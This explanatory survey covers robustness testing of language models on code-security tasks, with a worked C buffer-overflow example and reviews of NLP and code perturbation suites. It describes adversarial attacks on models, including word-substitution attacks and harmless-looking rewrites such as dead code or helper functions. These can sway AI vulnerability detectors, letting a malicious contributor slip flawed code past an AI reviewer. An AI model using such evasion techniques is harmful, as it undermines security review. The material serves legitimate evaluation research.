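# Robustness testing of language models on code security, and why it has no standard framework

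## Robustness and the code-security tasks under test

Robustness testing of language models on code security means changing a program, or a request for one, in a way that should make no difference, and then checking whether the model's answer is still right. In these tests, large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, decide whether code has a flaw that an attacker could use, repair such a flaw, or write code without one. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who study models on ordinary text, have several well-known toolkits for this kind of testing, but code-security researchers mostly build their own for each study.

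People already rely on models for this work. A reporter with no coding experience took six hours with two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites (Otto, 2026, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). A GitHub and Microsoft pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Anyone who receives such a finding has reason to ask how much it depends on the flaw itself and how much on how the code happened to be written.

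### Robustness, accuracy and new data

Robustness here means the degree to which a model's answer stays right when its input changes in a way that should not affect the answer. A perturbation is a controlled change that a tester makes to a prompt, a comment or a program. Many perturbations are mundane, such as the extra spaces, extra line breaks, added comments and blocks of code that can never run in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026). The clean score is the model's result on the unperturbed inputs, and a flip is a change in its answer between the original and the perturbed input.

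Accuracy, by contrast, is how often the model is right on a given set of inputs. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023) separate the two in their survey of models for code, *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models*, with the example of an accurate vulnerability predictor that changes its prediction when somebody renames a few local variables. They also describe how a malicious contributor could exploit this weakness at a company where a model checks every proposed change before it enters the codebase. If harmless edits can sway the model, the contributor can keep editing until the harmful code gets through.

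Comparing accuracy before and after a code change can hide changes in individual verdicts. If a detector classifies 150 of 200 functions correctly, and renaming identifiers turns 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, its accuracy stays the same even though 60 verdicts have flipped. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found changes in both directions. Rewriting a program without changing its function often made detection worse, but sometimes improved it by removing misleading surface cues. Testers therefore need to compare the answers for each original function and its rewritten version. Counting flips alone is not enough either, because a detector that answers "vulnerable" to everything never changes its verdict.

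There is little evidence so far that a high clean score makes a model likely to be robust. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six large language models and UniXcoder, a smaller code model that they had trained further on the detection task. UniXcoder had the best clean score, an F1 of about 0.85 against 0.61 to 0.66 for the others. F1 combines missed flaws and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect. But GPT-4o, one of the lower-scoring models, was the most robust, with a mean relative change in accuracy of about 4.4% under perturbation, compared with about 6.1% for UniXcoder and 19.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven models are too few to settle a correlation, and newer models have since replaced these. A model with a low clean score also has less accuracy to lose. Wu and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's odd gain on C++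 code under perturbation largely to its low clean accuracy on one of the subsets.

In other settings, robustness and accuracy can conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, for a simple classification problem, training a model to withstand hostile perturbations can lower its standard accuracy. The result concerns training and doesn't predict how any particular vulnerability detector will behave, but it does show that a better score on clean inputs doesn't guarantee robustness.

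Some authors use "robustness" more broadly. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), for example, includes in it a model's ability to generalise beyond its training data. Here that ability is called generalisation, because it needs a different kind of test. To find out whether a detector trained on web servers also works on image parsers, a tester must collect image parsers and establish the right answer for each. A robustness test starts from a function whose answer is already known and changes one thing about it. If the change is harmless, the old answer still holds, and any new error comes from the change or from randomness in the model's output, which repeated runs can estimate.

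### Flaws, records and the tools that find them

The CVE Program is an international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed flaws. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability, in short, as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage the product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The programme gives each flaw it records a CVE number, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The flaw in Otto's WordPress plugin, for example, is CVE-2026-124251. A CWE number identifies a class of flaw in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a community list that the American non-profit MITRE hosts. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the code that removes a particular vulnerability.

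Several older tools do part of the same work, and researchers often use them to judge what language models produce. A static analyser examines code without running it, typically by tracing whether data from outside can reach a dangerous operation. A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of random inputs and checks for failures. Testers often combine it with a sanitizer, which adds checks to the program so that it crashes with a report as soon as it misuses memory. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open source projects. An input that reliably triggers a flaw is called a proof-of-concept input, whether a fuzzer or a person found it.

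### A running example

The following C function takes bytes from outside, together with a length `n`, and copies the bytes into a 64-byte buffer.

```c
/* copy the name into a fixed buffer */
void read_name(const char *src, int n)
{
    char buf[64];
    if (n > 64)
        return;
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
    use_name(buf, n);
}
```

The check rejects only values above 64, and `n` is a signed integer, so negative values pass. If an attacker supplies −1, the function calls `memcpy`, C's standard copying routine, which takes its length as an unsigned number. On a typical 64-bit machine, the conversion turns −1 into 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. The copy then runs far past the end of the buffer and overwrites the memory beyond it.

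The mistake is common enough that MITRE has an entry for it, *CWE-839*, which covers code that checks a value against a maximum but not a minimum. The conversion that follows is a separate weakness, *CWE-195*, which MITRE illustrates with nearly the same function but a 512-byte buffer. The problem also occurs in real software. A record in the GCVE vulnerability database describes code in OpenEXR, a library for image files, that subtracts 4,113 from 21 and passes the result, −4,092, to `memcpy` as a length.

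The patched version changes one line:

```c
    if (n < 0 || n > 64)
        return;
```

The two versions behave identically when `n` is zero or greater. They differ only when `n` is negative, in which case the original writes outside its buffer and its behavior is undefined in C.

Now take the unpatched function and a detector that has correctly called it vulnerable. Renaming `n` to `len` throughout should not alter that verdict. Nor should rewording the comment to "store the name locally". The compiler discards comments, and it keeps the names of local variables only for debugging, so the running program is the same in both cases. A third harmless change moves the copy into a helper:

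```c
static void copy_name(char *dst, const char *src, int n)
{
    memcpy(dst, src, n);
}
```

`read_name` then calls `copy_name(buf, src, n)` where it used to call `memcpy`. The flaw is as reachable as before, but the incomplete check and the dangerous copy are now in different functions, and a detector needs both to connect them. Programmers make this kind of edit every day. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports on two successive versions of Mongoose, a networking library, that had the same vulnerability and the same behaviour. The later version had a copy-and-transmit step in a separate helper function. An AI agent found the flaw in the earlier version but followed false leads in the later one until its budget ran out.

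Adding the missing check, by contrast, should change the verdict, even though it alters fewer characters than moving code into a helper. A detector that calls everything vulnerable would get a perfect score on a test made up only of changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, so the test also needs the patched version, which that detector would get wrong.

### Four tasks and their right answers

Detection, the task in the example, is the simplest to state. The model receives code, often a single function, and answers whether it is vulnerable. Sometimes it must also name the CWE. Researchers treat the security label as the correct answer. Datasets such as BigVul, which Wu and colleagues used, contain functions from real C and C++ projects before and after a fix, with the earlier version labeled vulnerable. Researchers dispute how many of these labels are right.

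When the task is to write secure code, the model gets a request in words, and there is no single right answer. The code must do what the user asked and be free of vulnerabilities, but ordinary tests check only the first requirement. A tester who called `read_name` with lengths of 10, 64 and 65 would see it work perfectly. Security can also get worse when functionality does not. Wu and colleagues trained two open models further on online comments unrelated to programming. The models' code then passed functional tests at least as often as before, but its rate of security warnings rose by 16% in relative terms even when the comments were benign. The warnings came from two static analysers, Bandit and Pylint, which served as the oracle, meaning whatever decides whether an output is correct. Static analysers are a fairly rough oracle, though they are more dependable for comparing a model with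 itself than for counting its real flaws. The request is the natural thing to perturb in this task because, as Yang and colleagues point out, users with different levels of English ask for the same program in different words.

In repair, the model gets flawed code, sometimes with a crash report, and must return a patch. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, count a patch as successful only if it closes every known way of exploiting the flaw and introduces no wrong behaviour. Two frontier models seldom met that standard on six difficult CVEs, and some of their patches passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. For `read_name`, such a patch might reject −1, the value in the proof-of-concept input, but still accept −2. Comparing the model's patch with the original developer's would not solve this, because a flaw can have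 several good fixes. For the missing minimum, MITRE lists a second fix, which is to make the variable unsigned. The −1 then becomes a very large number before the check instead of after it, so `n > 64` catches it.

The last task gives the model a whole codebase to search. The model works as an agent, deciding step by step what to read and run, while the software around it, the harness, supplies tools, files and a budget. In the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, the agent must produce a proof-of-concept input that crashes the pre-patch version under a sanitizer but doesn't crash the patched version. This oracle is strict and doesn't require anyone to judge a written explanation, but it works only for flaws that a sanitizer can detect, mostly memory-handling errors.

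*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harder it is to find a vulnerability than to repair one, testing both on the same 920 vulnerabilities. The median codebase had 1,811 files and about 613,000 lines. Given the proof-of-concept input and the crash report, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working patch in 84.1% of cases. When it had to find, trigger and repair a flaw itself, it succeeded in 37.9%. That rose to 62.6% without the spending cap of $10 per task, so an agent's clean score depends on the budget as well as the model. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.6, but a robustness test of agents will still have to hold the budget fixed.

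### What NLP has, and whether code security wants it

NLP has suites that package tasks, perturbations, validity checks and scores so that others can rerun them. Each suite includes a catalogue, which is a named and versioned list of the perturbations it applies. Code security has no agreed equivalent, even though robustness was the most studied property in the survey by Yang and colleagues, with 27 of 146 papers. Wu and colleagues read 149 papers on AI for code and found that work on detection measured robustness only sporadically and that the field had no standardised security datasets. Their own experiment used six attacks from earlier work, while Zhu and colleagues derived 48 kinds of change from the histories of real projects. A detector's drop in performance under one of these lists can't be compared with its drop under the other.

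The other half of the question is whether the same thing would suit code security. If a tester swaps a synonym into a favourable film review, most readers can confirm at a glance that it is still favourable. After a change to `read_name`, someone has to establish that the program still behaves as it did and, separately, that an attacker can still reach the flaw. The material being perturbed and the oracle also differ between tasks. A stored label is enough for a detector, but an agent's proof-of-concept input has to be run against two builds of the program. A package designed around text and fixed labels therefore suits detectors far better than agents.

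## What NLP robustness suites contain, and whether they amount to a standard

The best-known NLP robustness suites appeared between May 2020 and November 2021. Models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa, were far smaller than today's, and researchers usually trained one for a single task, such as deciding whether a review was favourable. The suites overlap a lot, but each addresses a different practical problem.

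### Choosing what to test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that a single accuracy figure doesn't show where a model goes wrong. Their method, CheckList, gives the tester a grid to fill in, with a row for each capability the model should have, such as handling negation, names, typos or the order of events, and a column for each type of test.

A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple examples with known answers, much like a unit test in software. To test negation, for example, the tester writes a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and a program fills the slots to produce many sentences like "I didn't love the food." In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment model got 76.4% of these sentences wrong.

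An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the answer. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues took the tweet "@VirginAmerica I miss the #nerdbird in San Jose" and replaced San Jose with Denver. They counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and the probability also moved by more than 0.1. Two of the tested models treated a tweet as neutral if its probability of being positive was between one third and two thirds. If such a model gave the San Jose tweet 0.70 and the Denver version 0.64, the label would change from positive to neutral, but the model would pass because the probability moved by only 0.06. It would fail if the Denver version got 0.55. Google's model failed 20.8% of these location tests, and Microsoft's failed 7.0%.

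A directional test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, the tester adds "You are lame." to the tweet "@USAirways your service sucks". The tweet is already very negative, so the test requires only that the positive-sentiment score rise by no more than 0.1. A rise from 0.10 to 0.30 would fail. Google's model failed 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase, and Microsoft's failed 0.8%.

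Neither of these tests requires labeled tweets, but a model that gives every tweet the same score passes both, just as a detector that calls all code vulnerable never changes its verdict. CheckList addresses this with minimum functionality tests, which have known answers, and with directional tests, which can specify the expected answer. For example, if two questions about the population of England are duplicates, changing England to Turkey in one of them should change the verdict to "not duplicates". For the `read_name` function, renaming `n` makes an invariance test, and adding the missing check makes a directional test whose expected answer is "not vulnerable".

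In a small trial, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with NLP experience two hours to find faults in a model. Participants who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 significant bugs each. Those given the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those given both the list and the templates found 6.2. These numbers are rough because each group had only six people, and the participants wrote only minimum functionality tests. Most of the gain came from the list, which is the part of any suite that takes the least work to make.

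### Attacks, test collections and reports

In this literature, an attack is a program that searches for a change that makes a particular model fail. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) noted that researchers kept each attack in its own code repository, which made attacks hard to combine. They split each attack into four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method.

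TextFooler, a well-known attack described in *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), shows how the parts fit together. The search method ranks the words in a sentence by how much the model's answer depends on them. The transformation proposes replacements for the most important ones. The constraint allows only words whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, are close to the original's. The goal is a wrong answer, and the program keeps replacing words until it gets one or runs out of candidates. Sixteen published attacks are available in the same form, so a researcher can replace the synonyms with typos and keep the rest. A second paper also called *TextAttack* (2020), on lessons from designing the toolkit, describes an interface that works with any model and dataset.

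Several tools existed by 2021, but Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Robustness Gym* that each supported only some kinds of test, so testers had to combine several. Their toolkit supports transformations and attacks, along with two kinds of test that don't perturb anything: subpopulations, which are slices of existing data, such as film reviews under 50 words, and evaluation sets, which are separate collections of examples. In a three-hour session with Salesforce's sentiment team, they tried 172 subpopulations and found 12 where the model did clearly worse, by up to 18%. Simulated typing errors and paraphrases lowered its performance by 6%.

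Robustness Gym also helps testers share results by letting them save a collection of tests under a version number and generate a standard report from it. Goel and colleagues had good reason to add these features. In September 2020, they examined 3,301 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that only 6% came with any evaluation information.

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) covers 12 tasks, with 20 general transformations and 60 task-specific ones. Its results vary so much by transformation that a single averaged robustness score would mostly reflect which transformations were included. For ten systems that identify the names of people, places and organisations in a text, joining several texts together lowered the average F1 score by only 1.6 points, while writing out acronyms in full lowered it by 26. In another test, models judged the sentiment towards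 one thing in a restaurant review. This was a directional test in CheckList's terms, because the edits changed the correct answer, as when "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" became "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries". Average accuracy fell from 86.8% to 31.2%.

### Whether the changed text still has the same answer

In CheckList, the person writing an invariance test has to choose a change that preserves the label. The change can alter the meaning of the text as long as the right answer to the task stays the same. For example, swapping one city for another alters what a tweet says but not its sentiment. TextFlint has a more extreme example, in which "There is an apple on the desk" becomes "There is an imponderable on the desk". The new sentence is nonsense, but the replacement is still a noun, so the sentence can test part-of-speech tagging but little else.

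To check their transformations, Gui and colleagues used a program to score each altered text on five measures, such as the share of words replaced and the similarity between its embedding and the original's. They also had three native speakers rate 100 pairs of texts for each transformation in each task, scoring plausibility and grammaticality from 1 to 5. Neither rating measures whether the answer has changed. Replacing words with their antonyms can reverse what a sentence says, but it lowered the ratings only slightly. Robustness Gym can run transformations and attacks from other tools, such as TextAttack, so a tester who uses those depends on the original tools for any checks.

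Wang and colleagues built the most thorough check in this group into Adversarial GLUE. They ran automatic attacks against three models on five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of English comprehension tests. A program then discarded examples that failed to fool all three models and, for word-level attacks, those with more than 15% of the words changed. Five people labelled each remaining example, which was kept only if at least four agreed and their answer matched the original label.

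According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of automatic examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The detailed results don't quite support that. The program and the annotators together removed about 90%, but the program alone removed 60 to 80%, partly because the examples didn't fool a second or third model, which has no bearing on whether a sentence kept its meaning. Of the examples that reached the annotators, 30 to 40% were removed because the annotators disagreed and another 20 to 30% because they agreed on a different label. If both figures are shares of what the annotators saw, they rejected 50 to 70%. The rate for the raw output could be higher, since the program had already removed the most heavily rewritten sentences. Even 50% is a problem, because a model that reads such a sentence correctly is marked wrong and so looks less robust than it is.

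Models did badly even on the cleaned-up set. ELECTRA's average score fell from 93.2 on GLUE to 41.7 there, and DeBERTa, which did best on the cleaned-up set, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. These drops don't measure how often ordinary rewording would cause an error, because Wang and colleagues kept only the automatically generated examples that had already caused errors in three models.

### Brittlebench and the move to prompts

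Once people began using one general model for many tasks, the prompt became the obvious thing to perturb. PromptRobust, a 2023 benchmark by Kaijie Zhu and colleagues, tests language models on adversarial prompts, and an overlapping group followed it in 2024 with PromptBench, a general evaluation library. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) place PromptRobust among several earlier efforts that combine different kinds of perturbation, and argue that the field still had no principled way to measure how much a model's performance depends on the prompt's wording and layout.

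Brittlebench applies 15 kinds of perturbation, from typos and stray spaces to paraphrases and added personas, to six existing multiple-choice tests. These include MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Brittlebench tests GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. Newer models have since overtaken all eight.

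Adding five quotation marks before and after the text caused the largest average loss without worked examples in the prompt. It lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, by 21.6 percentage points, from 43.5% to 21.9%. (An earlier version of the paper gave the largest loss as about 12%.) With worked examples, the same padding lowered the model's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing would score about 20 to 25% on questions with four or five options, so the model was probably doing something other than choosing wrong answers. The scoring program reads only the letter inside a special answer tag, so it may have missed many answers given in another form. GPT-5 lost less than one point to the quotation marks and Claude lost about two, but GPT-5 lost 9.3 points to typos and Claude lost 6.5 to random runs of spaces. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude only a little, reducing its average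 loss on the three most damaging word-level perturbations from 2.8 points to 2.4.

A single perturbation changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but this counts any change, including two nearly equal models trading places. Rank correlations measure how much the order changed, with 1 meaning that it stayed the same. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines reordered the models considerably, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67. The correlations were 0.87 to 0.91 for split words or spaces around punctuation, which mostly swapped models that were next to each other in the ranking.

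Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into a part that comes from the questions and a part that comes from the perturbations. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of it that the model sees. Then

```
Var(Y) = Var_D( E_P[Y | D] )  +  E_D[ Var_P(Y | D) ]
```

The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, once each is averaged over its versions. The second measures how much the answers to the same question vary from version to version. Suppose a model sees two questions in four versions each, and gets the first right every time and the second right twice. The averages are 1 and 0.5, and the variance between them is 0.0625. The variance is 0 within the first question and 0.25 within the second, for an average of 0.125. The perturbations therefore account for two thirds of the total variance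 of 0.1875.

Perturbations accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models, and for more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude. These shares don't measure how much accuracy the models lost, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little variance, and a large share of it may amount to very few errors. Each model also answered each version only once, so the perturbation share includes any randomness in the model's output.

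Brittlebench treats a perturbation as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains what is needed to reach it. To check this, it had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest perturbations. GPT-5 found five failures, including one where splitting the phrase "greater than" changed the logic of the question. Three experts judged a smaller sample, and their verdicts matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. Because GPT-5 rejected so few questions, the other 6% were probably mostly questions that only the experts rejected, which would put their rejection rate well above five in 2,400.

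The team also tested models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where word-level perturbations made performance collapse almost completely. Models copied corrupted words from the prompt into their programs, writing `numbe r` instead of `number`, so the code didn't run even when the logic was right.

### Five kinds of typo

IBM Research published a tool called *perturber* in October 2026. Tran (2026) argues that existing tools tie perturbations to a particular benchmarking program, so researchers write their own for each study. Two studies that report results for "typos" may therefore have tested different edits, as the suites described here show.

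| Suite | Source | What it does to make a typo |
|---|---|---|
| CheckList | Ribeiro and colleagues | Swaps one character with its neighbour, as in "thakns" |
| TextFlint | Gui and colleagues | Inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces one letter in a word, with separate entries for keyboard slips, common misspellings and scanning errors |
| Adversarial GLUE | Wang and colleagues | Finds the words that matter most to the model and misspells those, as in "fo01ish" |
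| Brittlebench | Romanou and colleagues | Gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, and each character a 50% chance of changing |
| perturber | Tran | Has one entry for general character-level typos and another that imitates the mistakes people make when typing |

A model that handles one swapped letter may well fail when half the words are misspelt. Misspelling the words it depends on most is a different test. A paper could report the result of any of these tests as "accuracy under typos".

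Tran's answer is perturber, a catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families, each with a fixed name and settings. A program sends perturber a text, the name of a perturbation, its settings and a seed (a number that makes random choices repeatable), and gets back the altered text. Perturber doesn't run the model under test or compute a score. Perturbations that don't need a language model gave identical output in all 20 repeats. The 16 that do, such as paraphrases, aren't guaranteed to give the same output each time. Some of the 68 aren't robustness tests in the usual sense. One returns the text unchanged as a control, and Tran marks eight as out of scope because they insert hidden instructions or otherwise change the task.

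Users combine perturbations by applying them one after another, and the order affects the result. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives "Helloworld". When Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on pairs of perturbations, some pairs lowered its MMLU score by up to 45%, and the drop depended on which perturbation came first. Two studies that both report "typos plus padding" may therefore get different results because they applied the two in a different order.

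Tran also used a Llama model to judge whether the perturbations preserve meaning. Changes to layout, padding and conventions such as date formats scored a perfect 1.00, and word-level changes scored 0.74. The average was 0.67 for all in-scope perturbations and 0.15 for out-of-scope ones, so the judge could tell the two groups apart. But these figures come from only six input texts, as Tran acknowledges. The judge was also lenient in places. In one published example, it accepted a question beginning "Why did the capital of France" as having the same meaning as "What is the capital of France".

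Some of the low scores result from the criterion the judge applied. Perturbations that put an emotional appeal before a question scored poorly because the judge counted the appeal as a change to the message. Brittlebench counts the same kind of perturbation as preserving meaning because the right answer doesn't change. The two newest tools both call their perturbations "semantics-preserving" but use the term differently.

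The suites of 2021 shared code. TextFlint's attacks are based on TextAttack, Robustness Gym can call TextAttack, and Adversarial GLUE includes tests made with CheckList. The 2026 tools, Brittlebench and Perturber, draw on different code. Brittlebench takes most of its word-level perturbations from AugLy, a general library for altering data, and runs models through lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks. Perturber has its own implementations and an optional link to ten of Brittlebench's. Two tools are too few to show how many people still run CheckList or TextAttack, but neither has become the base for new robustness tests.

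### Toolkit, benchmark and standard

A full robustness suite has to settle all of the following, and most of the suites above settle only some of it:

- the tasks, and the original examples to perturb
- the catalogue of perturbations, with their settings, seeds and order
- how to check that the right answer hasn't changed, and who or what does the checking
- how the model receives the input, and how a program reads its answer
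- what counts as a failure, such as CheckList's 0.1 threshold
- how to combine the results into scores
- the form of the report, and a version number for everything above

A shared toolkit, such as TextAttack or perturber, gives everyone the same code for making perturbations. Each team still chooses its own data, settings and scoring, so two teams using the same toolkit can publish scores that aren't comparable. A shared benchmark, such as Adversarial GLUE, also fixes the examples and the scoring. Wang and colleagues keep the test set hidden and have entrants upload their models, which makes the scores comparable and cheating harder. But a fixed test set becomes outdated. Adversarial GLUE's automatically generated examples exploit weaknesses that BERT and RoBERTa had in 2021, whereas a toolkit can generate new examples for newer models.

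A test suite becomes an agreed standard when the people who build models, publish results about them or buy them use the same version and report the results in the same way, even if some of them would have designed the tests differently. A suite could settle every item on the list and still not be a standard if only its developers used it.

By that definition, NLP has several toolkits and several benchmarks but no standard for robustness. Goel and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on how to report results across different kinds of test, and Tran complained in 2026 that results from different studies aren't comparable. People who publish a new tool have a reason to find fault with the old ones, but readers can check the five kinds of typo for themselves. Image recognition, where many papers report results on the same robustness benchmarks, has come closer to a standard.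 Code-security researchers therefore have only parts of an NLP standard to copy, and ReCode, a robustness benchmark for models that write code, has already adapted some of them.

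## Applying language perturbations to code without changing the program

A prompt that asks a model to finish or inspect `read_name` contains both English and C. The English in the request, the comment and the words that make up the names helps a reader understand what the code is for, but the compiler ignores nearly all of it. The C determines what the machine does. Perturbations from the NLP suites need few changes to work on the English, but applied to the C they often produce a different program or code that does not compile.

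### Natural language and executable code

CheckList's typos swap neighbouring characters. The comment "copy the nmae into a fixed buffer" is still easy to understand. The same swap in the call to `memcpy` gives `mmecpy`, and the program no longer builds. Swapping the two digits in `char buf[64]` is worse, because `char buf[46]` still compiles. The check still allows lengths up to 64, so any length from 47 to 64 now writes past the end of the buffer, which adds a second vulnerability to the function.

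Variable names affect both how people read code and whether it compiles. Changing `n` to `len` is only a change of wording to a reader, but the code compiles only if the name changes in all four places where the function uses it. A new name can also clash with an existing one. Suppose the function checked `n > limit`, where `limit` was a global variable holding the maximum length. Renaming `n` to `limit` throughout the function would turn the check into `limit > limit`, which is always false, so the function would accept every length. The code would still compile, and a test with a length of 10 would still pass.

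Software engineers have long used metamorphic testing, which compares two outputs when neither is easy to judge alone. CheckList's invariance tests use the same idea. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of such tests on code models, found that the vast majority of studies used changes meant to preserve the program's behaviour. It also suggests that renaming works so well as a test because code models often split their input into identifiers or pieces of words, which can make them sensitive to a new name even when they can handle the code's structure.

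The two channels also mix when a model writes code. Romanou and colleagues corrupted only English words in HumanEval prompts, but the models copied the corrupted words into their programs. Adding text or changing the layout did less damage. A tester who perturbs only the request still has to check whether the model misunderstood it or merely copied its spelling.

### ReCode

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, made the first large port of NLP perturbations to code generation. They used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The model receives a function's first line and its docstring, the description that Python programmers put at the top of a function. In some tests it also receives the first half of a correct solution. It then has to write the rest. ReCode has more than 30 perturbations by its own count, in four groups:

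- **Docstrings.** Ten perturbations come from NL-Augmenter, an NLP library. They include typos, random capitals, synonyms, changes of tense, and translation into German and back.
- **Function names.** `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong`, `finf_char_long` or `discover_char_long`.
- **Code syntax.** These rewrite the half-finished solution by inserting code that never runs, turning `a<b` into `b>a`, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, or renaming the most frequent variable.
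- **Code format.** These add blank lines, exchange tabs and spaces, split the longest line in two, or turn the docstring into ordinary comments.

Wang and colleagues had to modify the NLP library NL-Augmenter because it treated code mentioned in docstrings as English. It could turn "Create a list a[][]" into "Create a list [a][]", for example. They parsed each prompt together with its reference solution, collected the names of functions, variables and types, and excluded those words from perturbation. This protects only exact matches. In one of their published examples, a request to find words "in a string" becomes "in a chain", presumably because Python's name for the type is `str`, so the English word was not excluded.

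To check whether the perturbations preserved meaning, five people who knew Python compared 150 original prompts with their perturbed versions. They rated the meaning of each pair as exactly preserved, slightly changed or totally changed. At least three of the five chose "exactly preserved" for 90% of the pairs. They also rated how natural the prompts looked, from 0 to 1. The originals scored 0.92, while the perturbed versions scored 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP. The perturbed versions scored lower mostly because of the typos.

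The paper supports these ratings with automatic similarity scores, which are much weaker evidence. A sentence-comparison model gave "interperse" and "intErpErse" a similarity of 0.21, although they differ only in capitalization. For code, the team used CodeBLEU, which compares the structure of two programs and how data moves through them. Its score falls after a harmless switch from `for` to `while`, but a change from `buf[64]` to `buf[46]` would leave both structure and data flow unchanged. Similarity scores measure how much a program has changed on the page, which is a poor guide to whether it still does the same thing.

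CodeGen-16B-mono, the largest Python-specialised model in the study, solved the following shares of the problems:

| Group | HumanEval, clean | HumanEval, perturbed | MBPP, clean | MBPP, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstrings | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| Function names | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| Code syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Code format | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

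The clean scores are higher in the last two rows because those prompts include half the solution. For the perturbed scores, a problem counts as solved only if the model succeeds on five random versions of every perturbation in the group, so these scores don't show how often one ordinary edit causes a failure.

Some individual failures were still striking, such as when renaming `remove_lowercase` to `removeLowercase` led the same model to convert the whole string to lower case instead of removing the lower-case letters. Increasing model size helped only partly. The average perturbed score rose from 17.4% for the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen to 21.7% for the 16-billion-parameter one, but the share of problems whose outcome changed in either direction also rose, from 27.9% to 35.9%.

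Generated code is easier to score objectively than ordinary text because a computer can run it against unit tests. Scoring generated text is largely a matter of opinion, since two good summaries of an article can share few words. ReCode judges completions only by unit tests, none of which concerns security, so a completion with a flaw like the one in `read_name` could get full marks.

ReCode's perturbations are still in use, though they do not suit every dataset. *SemRep* (2026) trains a model to rewrite code and takes its docstring, syntax and format perturbations from ReCode. The evaluation applies them to only one of its two benchmarks, EditBench, because KernelBench consists mainly of calls to a machine-learning library and contains little that they can change.

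### Later studies of characters, words and sentences

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, sorted perturbations by what they change (code, task description or comment) and by size (character, word, or sentence and statement). They combined 28 perturbations from ReCode with six attacks from OpenAttack, an NLP toolkit, to produce 38,692 altered prompts from HumanEval and MBPP. They tested six models with at most 8 billion parameters, the strongest of which was Llama 3 8B Instruct, and all six are far behind current models.

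They concluded that models are most robust to changes to whole statements and least robust to changes to words. For code, the evidence for this is weak. Llama's median HumanEval score was 65.2% after statement-level changes and 61.6% after word-level and character-level ones. But the prompt included half the solution for five of the six statement-level perturbations, and for only 50% of the others. Llama's median loss relative to the matching clean score was below 2% at every level.

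The levels also group very different edits together. Blank lines and dead code, which never runs, both count as statement-level changes. Blank lines lowered Llama's score by less than 1%, while dead code lowered it by 22% on HumanEval and 29% on MBPP. For CodeGen-2B-mono on MBPP, dead code cut the score from 45% to 4.3%. Swapping the sides of a comparison didn't lower that model's score, switching loops lowered it by 4%, and renaming variables lowered it by between 5% and 21%. ReCode had reported a 94% loss for the same model and dataset under all its syntax perturbations together, and took such losses as a sign that models understand syntax poorly, but most of the loss seems to come from dead code.

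Adding dead code is an odd way to test a model that has to continue a program, because the added lines become part of what the model continues. It is a more relevant test for a vulnerability detector, because anyone who wants to hide a flaw can easily add such lines.

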